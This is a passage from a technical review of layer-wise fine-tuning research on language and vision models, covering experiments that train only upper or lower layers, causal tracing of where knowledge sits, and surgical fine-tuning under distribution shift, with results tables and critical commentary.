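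Mismatch at the boundaries seems to have been a minor problem here, since averaging the layers there gave no statistically significant benefit. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute this to the short fine-tuning, on 30,000 to 40,000 examples, and expect averaging to matter after longer training. Their success with swaps may therefore not carry over to models that have moved further from their base.

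### Training only the upper or lower layers

Freezing layers during fine-tuning avoids some of the mismatch, because the trainable layers can adapt to the frozen ones. Freezing can also show which layers can learn a task, as when BERT learned MNLI in its last few layers, and in which layers learning it does harm.

In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on mathematics, updating only a few layers at one end of the model. They tested it on MMLU and on AddSub, a set of arithmetic word problems.

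| Number of layers trained | Bottom layers, AddSub | Bottom layers, MMLU | Top layers, AddSub | Top layers, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 43.95 | 3.29 | 43.95 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 40.37 | 13.42 | 43.85 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 41.45 | 14.68 | 43.68 |
| 6 | 11.14 | 41.71 | 17.22 | 43.88 |

Training the top six layers improved the model's arithmetic more than training the bottom six did, and barely changed its general knowledge. This is evidence against the claim that changes to late layers are especially damaging. However, a small change in the late layers could still hurt performance on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data more closely than MMLU's exam questions do. MMLU also covers many subjects and tasks besides mathematics, so it measures general retention rather than the ability to do mathematics in a new domain.

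The proposed method penalises changes to the lower layers more heavily. Tuning the older Llama-7B on commonsense questions with this method lowered its MMLU score from 29.8% to 28.3%. Ordinary LoRA lowered it to 25.7% in one comparison and 23.1% in another. Guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%, so the model had little knowledge to lose on this test, and part of the drop may come from trouble with the answer format.

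In their study of supervised fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also trained different fifths of the layers in OLMo2 models, using about the same number of LoRA parameters. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% after training only the second fifth from the input and 28% after training all the layers. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% after training only the top fifth and 19% after training all the layers. These in-domain scores suggest that training only the late layers is a poor way to teach mathematical reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with the rapid gains from Llama2's top layers on AddSub. However, the models and tests differ, and AddSub's simpler problems may depend more on producing a number in the right format.

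### Tracing knowledge before and after fine-tuning

The *L2-LoRA* experiments grew out of a comparison using *causal tracing*. The researchers add random noise to some of an input's token embeddings, which lowers the probability of the correct output $y$. They then put back the clean activation $v_\ell$ at one token and layer and measure how much of the probability returns:

$$\text{effect} = p(y \mid \text{noisy input},\, v_\ell) - p(y \mid \text{noisy input})$$

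If noise lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and restoring layer 5 raises it to 0.4, that layer's effect is 0.3. Zhang and colleagues added up these effects over the words of the answer, averaged the sums over many examples, and expressed each layer's result as a share of the total.

In Llama2-7B, the lower layers had the largest shares on mathematics, code and commonsense questions. In versions tuned for those subjects, the higher layers had larger shares. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general knowledge is in the lower layers and that fine-tuning moves task knowledge towards the higher ones.

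The higher layers' share of the total effect can grow without the lower layers losing anything. Suppose the effects add up to 6 in the lower half and 4 in the upper half before fine-tuning, and to 6 and 9 afterwards. The lower half's share falls from 60% to 40%, although its effect hasn't changed. Causal tracing also shows where restoring an activation can repair the output, which may not be where the weights store the knowledge. The tracing result is consistent with late layers learning the new task while older knowledge remains in the lower layers, but it doesn't show whether the late layers interfere with that knowledge.

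*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training does not change where models store factual knowledge, although it adapts old representations and develops new ones. The two findings can both be true, because recalling a fact and solving a mathematics problem may use different layers. If so, an upward shift is not a general effect of further training.

### Failures that begin at the input

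Even a perfect restoration of the late layers would not help with an input that the early layers already represent badly. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found evidence of this problem by repairing models one part at a time. They trained each model on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned a single block of layers on a small labelled set from a shifted target dataset while keeping the rest frozen. They then tested the model on more target data.

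The best block to tune depended on how the new data differed from the original training data. For CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, blur and similar corruptions, tuning only the first block of a ResNet beat tuning the whole network by almost three points on average. Tuning a middle block worked best when familiar categories contained new subtypes, such as different vegetables. Tuning the last layer worked best when the link between features and labels had changed, as in the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets, or when the researchers had reversed the numbering of the labels.

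They also tested CLIP's vision transformer on two natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years. The table gives accuracy on the target data.

| Part tuned on target data | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
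| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Lee and colleagues link the first result to differences in lighting between hospitals, which an early layer can correct before they affect the rest of the network. Recognising a building in another region depends more on shape and spacing, which may explain why tuning later blocks worked best for FMoW. The variation between three training runs was as large as 5.5 points for some rows, but the best choice for each dataset clearly outperformed tuning the whole network.

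Similar results appeared without target labels. The researchers adapted an ImageNet model to a stream of corrupted images by making its predictions more confident and consistent across altered copies of each image. Updating the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while updating the whole network reduced it to 1.8%.

These accuracies are out-of-domain relative to the source data, but the models had trained on examples from the target domain before the test. The results therefore show which layers are easiest to adapt, not which ones caused the original failure, since an early layer might learn to compensate for a fault in a later one. For the hospital images, one could check this by comparing early representations of the same tissue under different lighting. If the representations differ before the late layers run, and correcting that difference alone restores the right diagnosis,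 the failure began at the input.
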